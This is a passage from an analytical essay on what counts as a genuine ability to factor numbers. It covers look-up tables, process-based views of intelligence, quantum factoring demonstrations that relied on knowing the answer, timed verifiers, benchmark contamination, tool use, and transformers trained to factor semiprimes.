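Some philosophers reject Block's verdict on the machine itself. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that looks up each incoming pattern of nerve signals in a vast set of spreadsheets, sends the listed response to the body and opens the next sheet. Pelczar argues that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as a brain's has the same cognitive properties as that brain, whatever its internal wiring. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the conversation machine lacks intelligence, but attributes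 this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

Block's verdict about conversation is easier to accept than a similar verdict about factoring. Someone with a complete table of 2048-bit keys and their factors could read any message encrypted with those keys, and it would be strange to say that this person lacked the ability to get the factors. Block could agree, because he denied only that his machine's capacity to reply sensibly was intelligence.

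Defenders of the behavioural definition could add a condition about resources. Block considers the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while averting an exponential explosion of search. He replies that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on the internal process. The proposal is also ambiguous, since "averting" could mean avoiding the explosion altogether or postponing it for long enough.

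Neither reading works well for factoring. Aaronson notes that complexity theorists count the number field sieve as inefficient because its running time grows so fast. If a method must avoid such growth altogether, the number field sieve and every other published method for ordinary computers fail. If it only has to postpone the growth until the numbers are larger than anyone asks about, the table of 325 lines passes a test on small semiprimes.

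### Two methods with the same answers

Cognitive scientists have separate terms for systems that give the same answers and systems that also reach them in the same way. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) explains that the psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. To be strongly equivalent, they must also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations.

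The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction between three levels of description. The computational level concerns which function a system computes, the algorithmic level concerns the steps by which it does so, and the physical level concerns the device that carries out those steps. A clerk and a chip that both do trial division differ only at the physical level.

Trial division and Fermat's method are weakly equivalent for odd semiprimes, since each will find the same two factors if it has enough time. They differ at Marr's algorithmic level, and this affects how much work they do:

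| Semiprime | Trial division | Fermat's method | Stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8051 = 83 × 97 | 23 divisions | 1 square | 1 look-up |
| 8049 = 3 × 2683 | 2 divisions | 1,254 squares | 1 look-up |

A tester could therefore guess the method by timing the machine, without looking inside it. A trial-division program will be slower on 8051 than on 8049, a program using Fermat's method will be much slower on 8049, and a table will take about the same time on both. Timing is good evidence of the method but not proof, because someone could add a column of waiting times to the table to imitate either program.

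Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is too strict a standard for deciding whether a machine can factor. The 1970s computer that could only subtract and a laptop with a built-in division instruction can both do trial division, but they use different basic operations, so they are not strongly equivalent. A laptop emulating the old computer is strongly equivalent to it. Yet nobody would conclude that the laptop can factor 8051 only while emulating the old computer.

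Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a more useful account of what a table lacks. Yetman asks whether language models work partly by processing internal representations or entirely by memorisation and "stochastic table look-up". On this account, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables the system to behave robustly towards the thing, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it.

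In a trial-division program, the stored remainder meets all four conditions. For any number the program can hold, the remainder carries information about whether the current prime divides that number, and it determines whether the program stops or continues. Nothing in the table does this. Yetman argues that language models rely on representations for some of their behaviour, and that calling them look-up tables is therefore wrong, at least in those cases.

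### Attempting, failing and revising

Richardson and colleagues go further than Block and argue that intelligence is constituted by the process of attempting, failing and revising. On this view, a finished proof or painting is only a trace of the activity that produced it. They identify seven features of the process:

1. Generative trial and revision, which means making many attempts and changing them when they fail.
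2. Temporal extension, or returning to a problem on separate occasions and building on earlier work.
3. Engagement with uncertainty, which includes noticing that a question is badly posed and holding back from a confident answer.
4. Feedback with the medium, where the material, such as a proof or a dataset, changes the course of the work.
5. Value-laden framing, or judging which problems and moves are worth pursuing.
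6. Social and dialogical accountability, which means answering to people who can challenge the work.
7. A formative dimension, in which the work changes the person or machine doing it, and so changes how they approach the next problem.

They use these seven features to redefine strong equivalence. By their definition, two systems are strongly equivalent to the extent that they share the features, even if each realises them differently. Weak equivalence still means agreement in outputs. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and set it aside, because a brain and a language model are unlikely to share an algorithm and don't need to. A swarm of bees choosing a nest site has some of the features, and so does a slime mould that avoids places it has already explored.

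The number field sieve would do badly by this standard. It tests an enormous number of candidates and rejects most of them, but a rejection rarely provides information about the next candidate. It may run for weeks without reconsidering its approach. It doesn't choose the number or assess whether factoring it is worthwhile, and after it finishes it will treat the next number the same way. An auditor would find more of the seven features in the work of Lu and the coding agents, who adapted and tuned the software that factored RSA-260.

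AI agents have more of these features than the sieve does, but not all of them. Richardson and colleagues conclude that all nine kinds of agentic system they assessed carry out generative trial, although reasoning models do so only on hard problems. The systems that use tools also respond to feedback from their surroundings, but none of the nine kinds frames the problem it is solving. In other respects the systems only appear to carry out the process, for instance by producing text that looks like deliberation but doesn't reflect how they reached the answer.

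Richardson and colleagues propose measuring the features with "process audits", which give people and machines the same tasks and score how they go about them. One audit uses a question that seems to have a single answer but doesn't. A factoring example would be "The product of two primes has four digits and ends in 51. What are the primes?" Both 83 × 97 = 8051 and 17 × 103 = 1751 fit, so a good solver should point out that the question is incomplete. Another audit adds information partway through. If someone doing trial division learns that one factor lies between 80 and 90, it makes sense to skip ahead to 83, but an ordinary trial-division program has no way to use that information.

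The paper is theoretical and reports no audits of its own. It cites a study by Rmus and colleagues as evidence that process can be measured. The researchers gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and leading AI agents, and measures of process distinguished the two groups even on tasks where they did equally well.

Richardson and colleagues accept that one solver could reach a worse answer than another and still score higher. A mathematician who spent years trying and failing to factor RSA-260 by hand would probably outscore the software that succeeded. That may be the right result for intelligence as they define it, but it would be wrong for a capacity to factor, because the mathematician still doesn't have the factors.

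### When a different system fits human behaviour almost as well

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model that imitates people's choices. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that equal performance doesn't establish a shared mechanism, and call the mistaken inference the "ascription fallacy". Their framework, LAPITHS, has two main components.

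The Minimal Cognitive Grid scores a system from 0 to 1 on how closely its structure follows a theory of human cognition, how many kinds of task it covers and how well its performance matches people's. Structure counts for half of the score. Da Pelo and colleagues applied the grid to Centaur's performance on a game about space travel. The player chooses one of two rockets, lands on one of two planets and then chooses an alien that may hand over treasure. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time.

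According to the theory they used, people learn a little from each reward and take into account where each rocket is likely to go. They also remember their first choice until the reward arrives, and can hold only a few items in memory. Of these four features, Centaur has only the ability to retain earlier events. Its scores were 0.17 for structure, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for performance, which gives

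$$0.5(0.17)+0.25(0.37)+0.25(0.96)\approx 0.42$$

When Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights by 30%, the total ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

The other component tests whether systems without a human-like structure can produce the same behaviour. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models a file about the game's rewards, but no training on people's choices. They then measured the probability each model gave to the choices people made. On the scale they used, 0 is perfect prediction and a coin toss scores about 0.693. Centaur scored 0.51 and the five models scored between 0.54 and 0.58. A model psychologists designed for this kind of game scored 0.61.

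The gap between Centaur and the other models is small, but two problems weaken the comparison. The file listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which human players could not know in advance. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, little better than a coin toss. They also estimated probabilities using a different method from the one used for Centaur.

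So the five models had a hint, like the factoring system that uses the fact that every number on the test is a multiple of 83. This supports the claim that a system can come close to people's behaviour by a method people didn't use. We learn little from it about how well the models would predict people without the hint. The result also can't show that the five models lack cognition, because that depends on whether the theory behind the grid is right about what cognition requires.

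The grid also doesn't measure how well a system does a task. Suppose people take two minutes over a four-digit semiprime and get 60% of them right, while a program gets every one right almost instantly. The grid lowers the program's accuracy score to 0.71 for being 40 percentage points better than people, and gives it 0.5 for speed and 0 for error pattern, because it doesn't make human mistakes. With equal weights, its performance match is about 0.40. A program that was as slow as people and made the same mistakes would score 1. That makes sense for researchers who want a model of human thinking, but a tester who wants to know what a machine can factor should use a different measure.

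### Methods that people don't use

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, reject the idea that a model must use a human method to be competent. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a language model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one, however well the model performs. In their view, a model that had learned a general algorithm for addition could be competent even if no person adds that way, but one that had memorised a giant table of sums would not be, because it could not deal with new sums.

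Millière and Rathkopf also warn against building facts about the human brain into the definition of a competence. If factoring required neurons by definition, we would know without any experiment that a silicon chip can't do it. They want such questions to be empirical. Researchers can start by looking for abilities like our own, as long as they are prepared to revise their list of abilities when they find out how the machine works.

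The second bias they describe is assuming that a model that fails a task must lack the competence. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test after giving the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. Comparing a person who factors 8051 on paper with a model that has to answer immediately would be unfair in the same way.

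None of this counts against Block, who used his Martians to make the same point and also rejected the look-up table. Richardson and colleagues mostly avoid the objection of chauvinism too, since they allow bees and language models to realise the features in their own ways. But they drew the features largely from accounts of how scientists and artists work, and the number field sieve scores poorly on them even though its method is completely general. Generality seems a better test for the narrower question of whether a system can factor.

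Generality is hard to use as a test because a table that lists the factors of every semiprime up to some limit leaves no new cases in that range, and any real program has a limit as well. With more memory, however, the program could factor larger numbers using the same instructions, while the table would need new entries.

Block considered a similar objection to his conversation machine. With unlimited memory and no distractions, people could perhaps keep up a sensible conversation for ever, but the machine would run out of recorded lines. He "cheerfully" accepted this, but pointed out that the objection gives up defining intelligence by behaviour alone, because we have to know which part of a system is the mechanism and which is the memory. The two are easy to tell apart in a factoring program. Block warned that they might not be separable in people, and the same could be true of a trained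 network, whose stored numbers may hold both memorised answers and a procedure.

### Which of the seven methods count

The factoring program has a genuine capacity, for numbers small enough for it to finish factoring, because its method is general. The stored table lacks a genuine capacity even where its answers are perfect. The tipped-off system can reliably test whether 83 divides a number, which is a real but much smaller ability. A network that has learned from examples could fall on either side, because the same success rate might come from a partly general procedure or from a collection of shortcuts. The novelist who makes up "71 and 113" has no method for finding factors.

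Supporters of this view can disagree about the emulated clerk. Block imagined a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thought it would not be intelligent, because it would only be "computing elementary particle trajectories so as to mimic your doing philosophy". One could say the same of a program that emulates the clerk particle by particle. But Millière and Rathkopf's standard favours the emulation, since the clerk's procedure works for new numbers and the program reproduces it. For factoring, their standard is more convincing than Block's reasoning, because the remainders on the modelled page still determine when the clerk stops, even though the program calculates trajectories.

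The relay resembles another of Block's examples, a two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end. The radio gives sensible replies only because that person answers the questions. Block thought that his machine had a capacity the radio lacked, because the machine's programmers had finished their work before anyone asked it anything. He also described a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess well.

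## Whether the test or a helper supplied the answer

When Jones copies one grandmaster's moves against the other, the grandmasters are the ones playing brilliant chess. Similarly, a system can't produce the correct factors of a large semiprime by luck. Either something worked them out or somebody already knew them, usually from multiplying two primes to make the number. The answer alone doesn't show how much of this the system under test did. Physicists have argued about the same question for more than a decade, because several quantum computers have "factored" numbers with circuits that their builders designed using knowledge of the factors.

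### How a quantum computer factors 15

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Monz, Nigg and colleagues (2015), in *Realization of a scalable Shor algorithm*, explain it with the number 15:

1. Pick a random whole number below 15, called the base, such as 7. If the base shares a factor with 15, as 6 or 10 would, Euclid's algorithm finds that factor and the job is done.
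2. Divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. Starting from 7⁰ they run 1, 7, 4, 13, then 1 again, and the cycle repeats. Its length, 4, is the period.
3. Raise 7 to half the period, which gives 7² = 49, and take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.

This works for the same reason as the quadratic sieve. Dividing 49 by 15 leaves 4, and the squares of 4 and 1 leave the same remainder when divided by 15. When a base fails, as 14 does by giving only 1 and 15, the algorithm starts again with another.

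Only the second step is hard. For a large semiprime, the period can be hundreds of digits long, so nobody could work through the powers one at a time. A quantum computer holds the exponent in a register of quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in a combination of many values at once. It computes the remainders for all those exponents together. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes measuring the register likely to reveal the period.

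A three-qubit register counts from 0 to 7. If the period is 4, the reading is 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability. Dividing 2 or 6 by 8 gives 1/4 or 3/4, and the denominator is the period. A reading of 0 or 4 doesn't reveal the period, so the experimenter has to run the machine again.

### Factoring with a coin

Early quantum computers had too few reliable qubits to do the multiplications for an arbitrary base. Experimenters therefore simplified the circuit to suit the number they were factoring, and called this "compiling" the algorithm. Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013), in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer*, showed how far the circuit could be simplified. According to a blog report of Smolin's talk, *Simple circuit "factors" arbitrarily large numbers*, they had noticed that the demonstrations used fewer qubits even as the number being factored rose from 15 to 21, and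 wanted to understand why.

The main trick is to choose a base with a short period, so that the machine has fewer distinct remainders to hold. Smolin and colleagues showed that every product of two different odd primes has a base with a period of 2. This base has to be one more than a multiple of one prime and one less than a multiple of the other. For 8051, the base 1163 works because it is 14 × 83 + 1 and also 12 × 97 − 1. Its square is 168 × 8051 + 1, so the remainders alternate between 1 and 1163. 1162 shares the factor 83 with 8051, and 1164 shares the factor 97.

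The difficulty is finding 1163. The only other base below 8051 that works this way is 6888, and the quick way to calculate either one starts from the factors, 83 and 97. For a number the size of RSA-768, nobody would find such a base by chance. Anyone who had one could get the factors with Euclid's algorithm, without a quantum computer.

With a period of 2, the circuit needs two qubits, however large the number is. A general circuit for RSA-768, which has 768 bits, would need 1,154 by Smolin and colleagues' count. The experimenter reads only one of the two qubits, which comes out as 0 or 1 with equal probability. A coin toss has the same odds, so Smolin and colleagues tossed coins to factor 15, RSA-768 and a 20,000-bit semiprime they had made themselves. Once the tosses include both a head and a tail, the experimenter can declare that the period is 2 and use Euclid's algorithm to find the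 correct factors.

Smolin and colleagues used the published factors of RSA-768 to calculate the base before they tossed the penny, so nobody would say that the penny can factor. Given a semiprime whose factors were unknown, they could not have chosen the base, and more tosses would not have helped.

Smolin and colleagues didn't mind an ordinary computer helping to design a quantum circuit, as long as it did not use the answer. They proposed judging factoring experiments by the length of the period found, not the size of the number factored. This rules out the coin but may not be enough. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, argues that the multiplications distinguish factoring from simpler kinds of period finding. As far as Gidney knows, every experiment reported to have factored 21 skipped them.

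Gidney also shows that 15 is unusually easy to factor, even for an experimenter who doesn't cheat. The circuit that factored 15 in 2001 has 21 entangling gates when its larger gates are broken into two-qubit ones. Gidney's circuit for factoring 21 has 2,405. To factor 15 with base 2, the machine multiplies by 2, then by 4, and after that only by 1, which takes no gates. Multiplying by 4 only moves the bits around, because 15 is one less than a power of two. For 21, the multipliers after the first alternate between 4 and 16 and never reach 1. Success with 15 is therefore poor evidence that the same machine could factor 21.

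### What the experimenters say they were testing

Many of the experimenters never claimed that their machines could factor in general. The IBM group that factored 15 in 2001 wrote in *Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance* that the work did not imply their method would scale up. Later experimenters factored 15 with photons. According to *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025), they focused on producing and measuring entanglement, a quantum link between qubits, and relied on prior knowledge of the factors. Even Smolin and colleagues regarded such runs as useful demonstrations of technology.

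Factoring 21 is a good example of what such a run can test. Martín-López, Laing and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental realisation of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using qubit recycling*, reused a single qubit in place of a whole register. They chose 21 because every usable base for 15 has a period of 2 or 4, and for those periods a register that has lost its quantum behaviour can give the same readings as a working one. For 21 with the base 4, the remainders 1, 4, 16 repeat with a period of 3. Theory predicts the four possible two-bit readings with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, and the measured distribution matched this closely. When they simulated a loss of quantum coherence, the probabilities became nearly equal. Comparing the distributions therefore tests the hardware, and coin flips would fail the test because they make all four readings equally likely.

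Martín-López and colleagues also said they built the circuit for this one case, after calculating every state it would pass through. Anyone who has calculated those states has already seen the remainders repeat after three steps, and needs only Euclid's algorithm to find the factors.

More recent experimenters are blunter about relying on prior knowledge of the answer. Rines, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of a Logical Architecture Uniting Motion and In-Place Entanglement*, factored 15 with the easy base 11 and wrote that circuits like theirs depend on knowledge "effectively equivalent to knowing the answer in advance". They were testing whether spreading each qubit's information over several atoms would reduce errors, and it did, by up to a factor of two on their measure. *From Period Finding to Lattice Sampling* (2026) likewise reports using a special circuit for 15 to study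 how noise affects the Fourier transform without the multiplications complicating the results.

Monz and colleagues did try to factor 15 without using the answer. Their machine stored its qubits in five calcium ions and used five different bases, four of which had the longer period of 4. They took some shortcuts, such as replacing the first multiplication with a simpler circuit, which works for any number because that multiplication always starts from 1. They built full multipliers for the later multiplications, because simplifying those would have meant listing every input that might reach them, which for a large number would be as hard as factoring it.

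A simplification seems fair if the experimenter could still make it for a large number whose factors nobody knows, and unfair otherwise. Monz and colleagues' machine produced a usable result about half the time, as theory predicts, so about eight runs are enough to find the period with over 99% confidence. The machine had a real capacity to factor, though only for the number 15.

### An 8-bit computer, an abacus and a dog

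Other claims of quantum factoring involve much larger numbers. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) matched some of them using a 1981 VIC-20, an abacus and a dog named Scribble.

The paper is a joke with a serious point, and its three helpers work differently. The VIC-20 program is a stored table, since it finds 15, 21 and 35 in a multiplication table. The abacus does real division. Scribble, the dog, barked three times, which is a correct factor of both 15 and 21, and later five times, which is a factor of 35. In this report's terms the dog is a tipped-off system, and its owner supplied the tip by playing ball with it until it had barked enough times.

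The most impressive record was a claim by Chao Wang and colleagues to have factored ten 2048-bit numbers, the size of today's RSA keys, on a machine made by D-Wave. The two primes in each number were only 2 or 6 apart, which makes their product one less or nine less than a perfect square. Gutmann and Neuhaus therefore add 9 to the number and take the whole-number square root. The factors are the root plus and minus 3 if nothing is left over, or plus and minus 1 if 8 is left over.

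The method works just as well on small numbers. Adding 9 to 7387 gives 7396, which is 86², so the factors are 83 and 89. Adding 9 to 5183 gives 5192, which is 72² + 8, so the factors are 71 and 73. This is Fermat's method in the one case where the first square is sure to work. Properly generated RSA keys don't have this weakness, because their two primes must be much further apart.

The program correctly factored all ten of Wang and colleagues' numbers, even though Gutmann and Neuhaus ran it on an emulated VIC-20 rather than a real one. The emulation finished in under a second on a modern laptop. A real VIC-20, which has no instruction for multiplying or dividing, would take about 16.5 seconds for each number.

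Several other records also used numbers with factors close together. Fermat's method needs only one square for each of these:

| Year of the record | Number | Factors | Difference of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 143 | 11 × 13 | 12² − 1² |
| 2014 | 56,153 | 233 × 241 | 237² − 4² |
| 2018 | 4,088,459 | 2017 × 2027 | 2022² − 5² |
| 2019 | 1,099,551,473,989 | 1,048,589 × 1,048,601 | 1,048,595² − 6² |

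Gutmann and Neuhaus's other complaint is about preprocessing. In the 2019 record, an ordinary computer did most of the work by turning the factoring problem into a different problem that a three-qubit circuit could solve. In *Quantum computing motte-and-baileys*, Aaronson describes asking Zapata Computing, the company behind the record, what it meant by the claim. The company replied that it meant only the modest interpretation, but many people stayed as excited as if the ambitious one were true.

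Gutmann and Neuhaus accept that the scientists who factored 15 and 21 never claimed to be setting records, and blame the media for adding that. In a later talk, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records on an 8-bit Home Computer* (2025), they excuse the runs on 15, 21 and 35 as proofs of concept. For anyone who does want to claim a record, they propose these standards:

- Each prime has 64 or 128 bits, which is too large for a simple search.
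- The primes are far apart, and each has a random mix of equally many ones and zeros in binary.
- No computer preprocesses the number.
- The experimenters don't know the factors. Somebody outside the experiment multiplies the primes, hands over the product and discards the primes.
- The machine factors ten such numbers.

The ban on preprocessing is too strict if taken literally, since Shor's algorithm relies on an ordinary computer to prepare the multiplications and run Euclid's algorithm at the end. When Gutmann and Neuhaus set out the procedure, they forbid only preprocessing that turns the problem into an entirely different one, which is more reasonable.

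A larger difficulty is that a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, can factor numbers of this size. Ten correct answers would prove that something in the laboratory had factored the numbers, but it might have been a Raspberry Pi rather than the quantum computer. Only the rule about preprocessing excludes this, and someone would have to inspect the experiment to check that the rule was followed, because the factors alone wouldn't show it.

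### A test with a clock

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has an open problem that uses timing to exclude known methods. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* asks for a program that factors semiprimes much faster than any published method for ordinary computers. Whoever submits a program, whether a person or an AI system, may choose the sizes of the two primes but not the primes themselves. A checking program, the verifier, then does the following:

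1. It picks two primes of the chosen sizes and multiplies them.
2. It starts the submitted program in a fresh process, gives it the product and times it from start to finish.
3. It reads the last line of the output, which should contain the two factors.
4. It repeats this until 30 minutes have passed or the program has had 20 numbers.
5. For each correct answer, it estimates how long the best known method would have taken and divides that by the time the program took.

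The resulting speed-up counts only if it exceeds about 160,000, and one success is enough. That figure is the product of three allowances: 16 for the number of processor cores the program might use, 10 for errors in the estimate and 1,000 for the improvement Epoch AI wants. A program that spends the whole half hour on one number has to find factors that the best known method would have taken more than nine years to find on a single core.

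Timing the program excludes several systems that would pass if only the factors were checked. Suppose a submitter asks for one prime between 8 and 16. It can only be 11 or 13, so a program can always find it with two divisions. Known methods also find such a small factor almost instantly, so the program scores 0. Epoch AI's example submission is a relay that passes the number to the factoring command in Sage, a free mathematics package. It would return correct factors for numbers of moderate size but would also score 0.

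A relay to a faster helper would be harder to rule out. The published rules don't mention network access. With access, the program could in principle send the number to a data centre where hundreds of thousands of processors ran the number field sieve. The verifier would then credit the program with a speed-up that came from the data centre's hardware.

A low score is also weak evidence, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A method 1,000 times faster than any known one would be a sensation among mathematicians but would score 0. The problem is still listed as unsolved.

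### When the test is in the training data

Most tests of AI systems can't generate new questions as easily as Epoch AI's verifier can. A typical benchmark is a fixed list of questions with answers, and its makers usually publish it so that other researchers can use it. Copies then spread through code repositories, forums and papers. Companies train language models on text gathered from the web, so a model's training data may include the questions, and sometimes the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make part of a model work like a stored table of answers without anybody intending it.

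Developers try to remove test questions from the training text by searching it for long runs of identical words, but this misses rewordings and translations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* notes, however, that overlap between test and training data can be acceptable where generalization isn't the priority. If a tester only wants to know whether a model has learned the chemical elements, it is fine for the model to have read a list of them.

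In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and gave the correct final answer to 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the questions from a newer benchmark compiled after Qwen2.5 came out.

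This is strong evidence that the Qwen model had memorised many of the questions. It may still be able to solve some of them, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may still know the subject. To find out, a tester needs questions the model can't have seen. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when training rewarded them at random. Wu and colleagues rechecked this result using a program that generates random arithmetic problems. On these new problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

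Another approach is to rewrite old questions. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for North American undergraduates, and changes the variables and constants in some of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points lower on the rewritten versions.

A small change can make a problem harder, so a drop like this is not always due to memorised answers. Fermat's method tries only one square to factor 8051, but 1,254 to factor 8049. A program that used this method with a strict time limit would get the first number right and the second wrong, and would look as though it had memorised the answer for 8051.

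*MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) made two kinds of change to math problems, one that kept the original method of solution valid and one that broke it. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points on the second kind, and the researchers found models applying a familiar method without checking whether it still fitted the problem. Those models had learned a method and not just an answer, but the method was less general than their scores on the original questions suggested.

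With brand-new questions, evaluators don't have to compare difficulty with an old version. The *MathArena* project (Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but the best models also did well on hard competitions held in 2025, and contamination could not account for those results.

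### Who gets the credit when a model calls a program?

In February 2025 the cryptographer Jon Callas typed "factor 2323" into Google, and he reproduces the result in *Has quantum cryptanalysis actually achieved anything?* (Callas, 2025). The AI-written answer at the top correctly ruled out 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, then stated that 2323 divided by 13 is 179, although 13 × 179 is 2327. Just below, a separate box of facts about the number gave the right factors, 23 and 101.

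If we count everything on the page as one system, it produced both a right answer and a wrong one. The language model alone got the answer wrong. If the model had copied its answer from the box, a tester who saw only that answer would have marked it correct.

Many current models can do better than copying by writing a short program, running it and reporting the result. One can reasonably argue that the model deserves credit for whatever it achieves this way. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. Similarly, a factoring program that a model can always run might be part of the model's abilities.

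Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to something doesn't make it a part of you. A person who can phone a mathematician at any hour hasn't learned to factor. Whichever side is right about minds, a tester can avoid much of the dispute by saying exactly which system has the ability. The program can factor, and so can the model and program together. Defenders of the systems reply similarly credit the whole room with understanding. Whether the model can factor without the program needs a separate test.

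*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* asks evaluators to identify the "evaluated subject", meaning whatever the claim is about, by details such as its version and architecture. It puts auxiliary tools under "operational context", along with settings such as how randomly the model picks its words. This is fine as long as the report mentions the tools. But a factoring program may do all the factoring, which makes it odd to treat as context. When a tool can do most of the task, it is clearer to include it in the subject of the claim.

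A tester can measure what each part of a system contributes by running the parts separately and together. Suppose a program factors all of a hundred 60-digit semiprimes and a model without tools factors none. If the two together get only 97 right because the model miscopies three of the numbers, the model's only effect on that task is to lower the score.

The result changes if the task is to find the secret exponent for an RSA key. The program can't read the question, so the model has to identify factoring as the first step, send the right number to the program and use the two primes to calculate the exponent, which is 3149 for the toy key of 8051. Neither part could do this alone, so the score for the pair measures something that neither separate score does.

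The number field sieve and Claude both contributed to factoring RSA-896. The sieve found the factors, running on software that Claude had adapted. According to a Japanese summary of Weis's account, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Claude also managed the computation across up to 2,048 graphics processors, using time left over between other jobs.

The record is good evidence that Claude can do such engineering under Weis's direction, but it is not evidence that Claude could factor even a 30-digit number without a program.

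### Scores with and without tools

AI companies now often publish separate scores for a model with and without tools. When OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that the model scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python programs. OpenAI added that the second score should not be compared with those of models without tools.

That advice is sound, particularly for this exam. Human contestants may not use calculators, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can sometimes find the right one by trying them all. A score with Python shows what a user of the model can expect, but the score without it is a better guide to how the model would do in the actual contest.

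"With tools" can also mean a web search, so contamination is possible even if the training data was clean. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that searched the web while answering benchmark questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

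The same problem is clearer in factoring. A model with a factoring program and no web access would need years of processor time to factor RSA-896, but a model with a browser can open the page where Weis printed both primes.

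## What networks trained on arithmetic compute inside

A network that has learned to factor from examples uses no outside tools, but its training may have supplied much of the answer. It may have memorized answers, learned shortcuts that depend on how the examples were made, or learned a method that works on new numbers. Researchers often can't tell which from the success rate alone, so they also vary the test and examine what the network computes internally.

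The main study of learned factoring appeared in November 2026. O'Donoghue and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on semiprimes paired with their factors. They didn't build in any factoring algorithm or number theory.

### Covering up the bits of 83 and 97

The networks receive every number in binary. If the factors have up to seven bits, 8051 becomes 01111101110011, followed by 1100001 for 97 and 1010011 for 83. During training, the program hides a run of neighbouring bits in each factor, sometimes the whole factor, but leaves 8051 visible, and adjusts the network to restore the hidden bits. This is a form of diffusion, a technique better known from image generators, in which a network learns to repair damaged examples and can then generate a new one from a completely damaged input.

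Repairing a partly covered answer is much easier than factoring. If the program hides the last four bits of 97 and the first four of 83, the factors of 8051, the network sees 110???? and ????011. The larger factor must lie between 96 and 111, so the smaller one must lie between 73 and 83. Only 75 and 83 in that range end in 011 in binary, and 75 doesn't divide 8051, so the smaller factor is 83.

O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated how accurate a network could be if it could do this kind of arithmetic but could not factor. It would copy the visible bits, about a third of the total, work out some others by division and guess the rest. It would get about 73.2% of the bits right, and the team's actual networks for larger factors levelled off at about this accuracy. No network factored any test number until its average error fell below that of the hypothetical network.

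### Guessing, covering and guessing again

After training, the network starts with both factors fully covered and predicts every bit. The program then covers a new run of bits in each factor, and the network predicts again, with its earlier probabilities as an extra input. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps, with the covered runs getting shorter. The program multiplies the two guesses only at the end, so the network gets no feedback during these steps on whether its guesses are correct.

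O'Donoghue and colleagues tested three networks on 1,024 numbers each, with one attempt per number:

| Longest factors | Longest numbers | Success with 1,024 steps | Success with 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 30 bits | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| 20 bits | 40 bits | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 34 bits | 68 bits | 0% | 0% |

The first two networks had 325 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the third had 12 billion.

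The 87.6% result is the best evidence in the study that a network found factors by itself, because no search or check helped it choose. A random pick from the 3,512 primes below 2¹⁵ would be a factor only about once in 1,750 tries. Someone who judges by reliable output should therefore say that this network can factor most numbers of up to 30 bits. The network uses far more computation than trial division by primes, which needs at most 3,512 divisions and never fails, while each of the network's 16,384 steps involves all its parameters.

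### How much the search contributes
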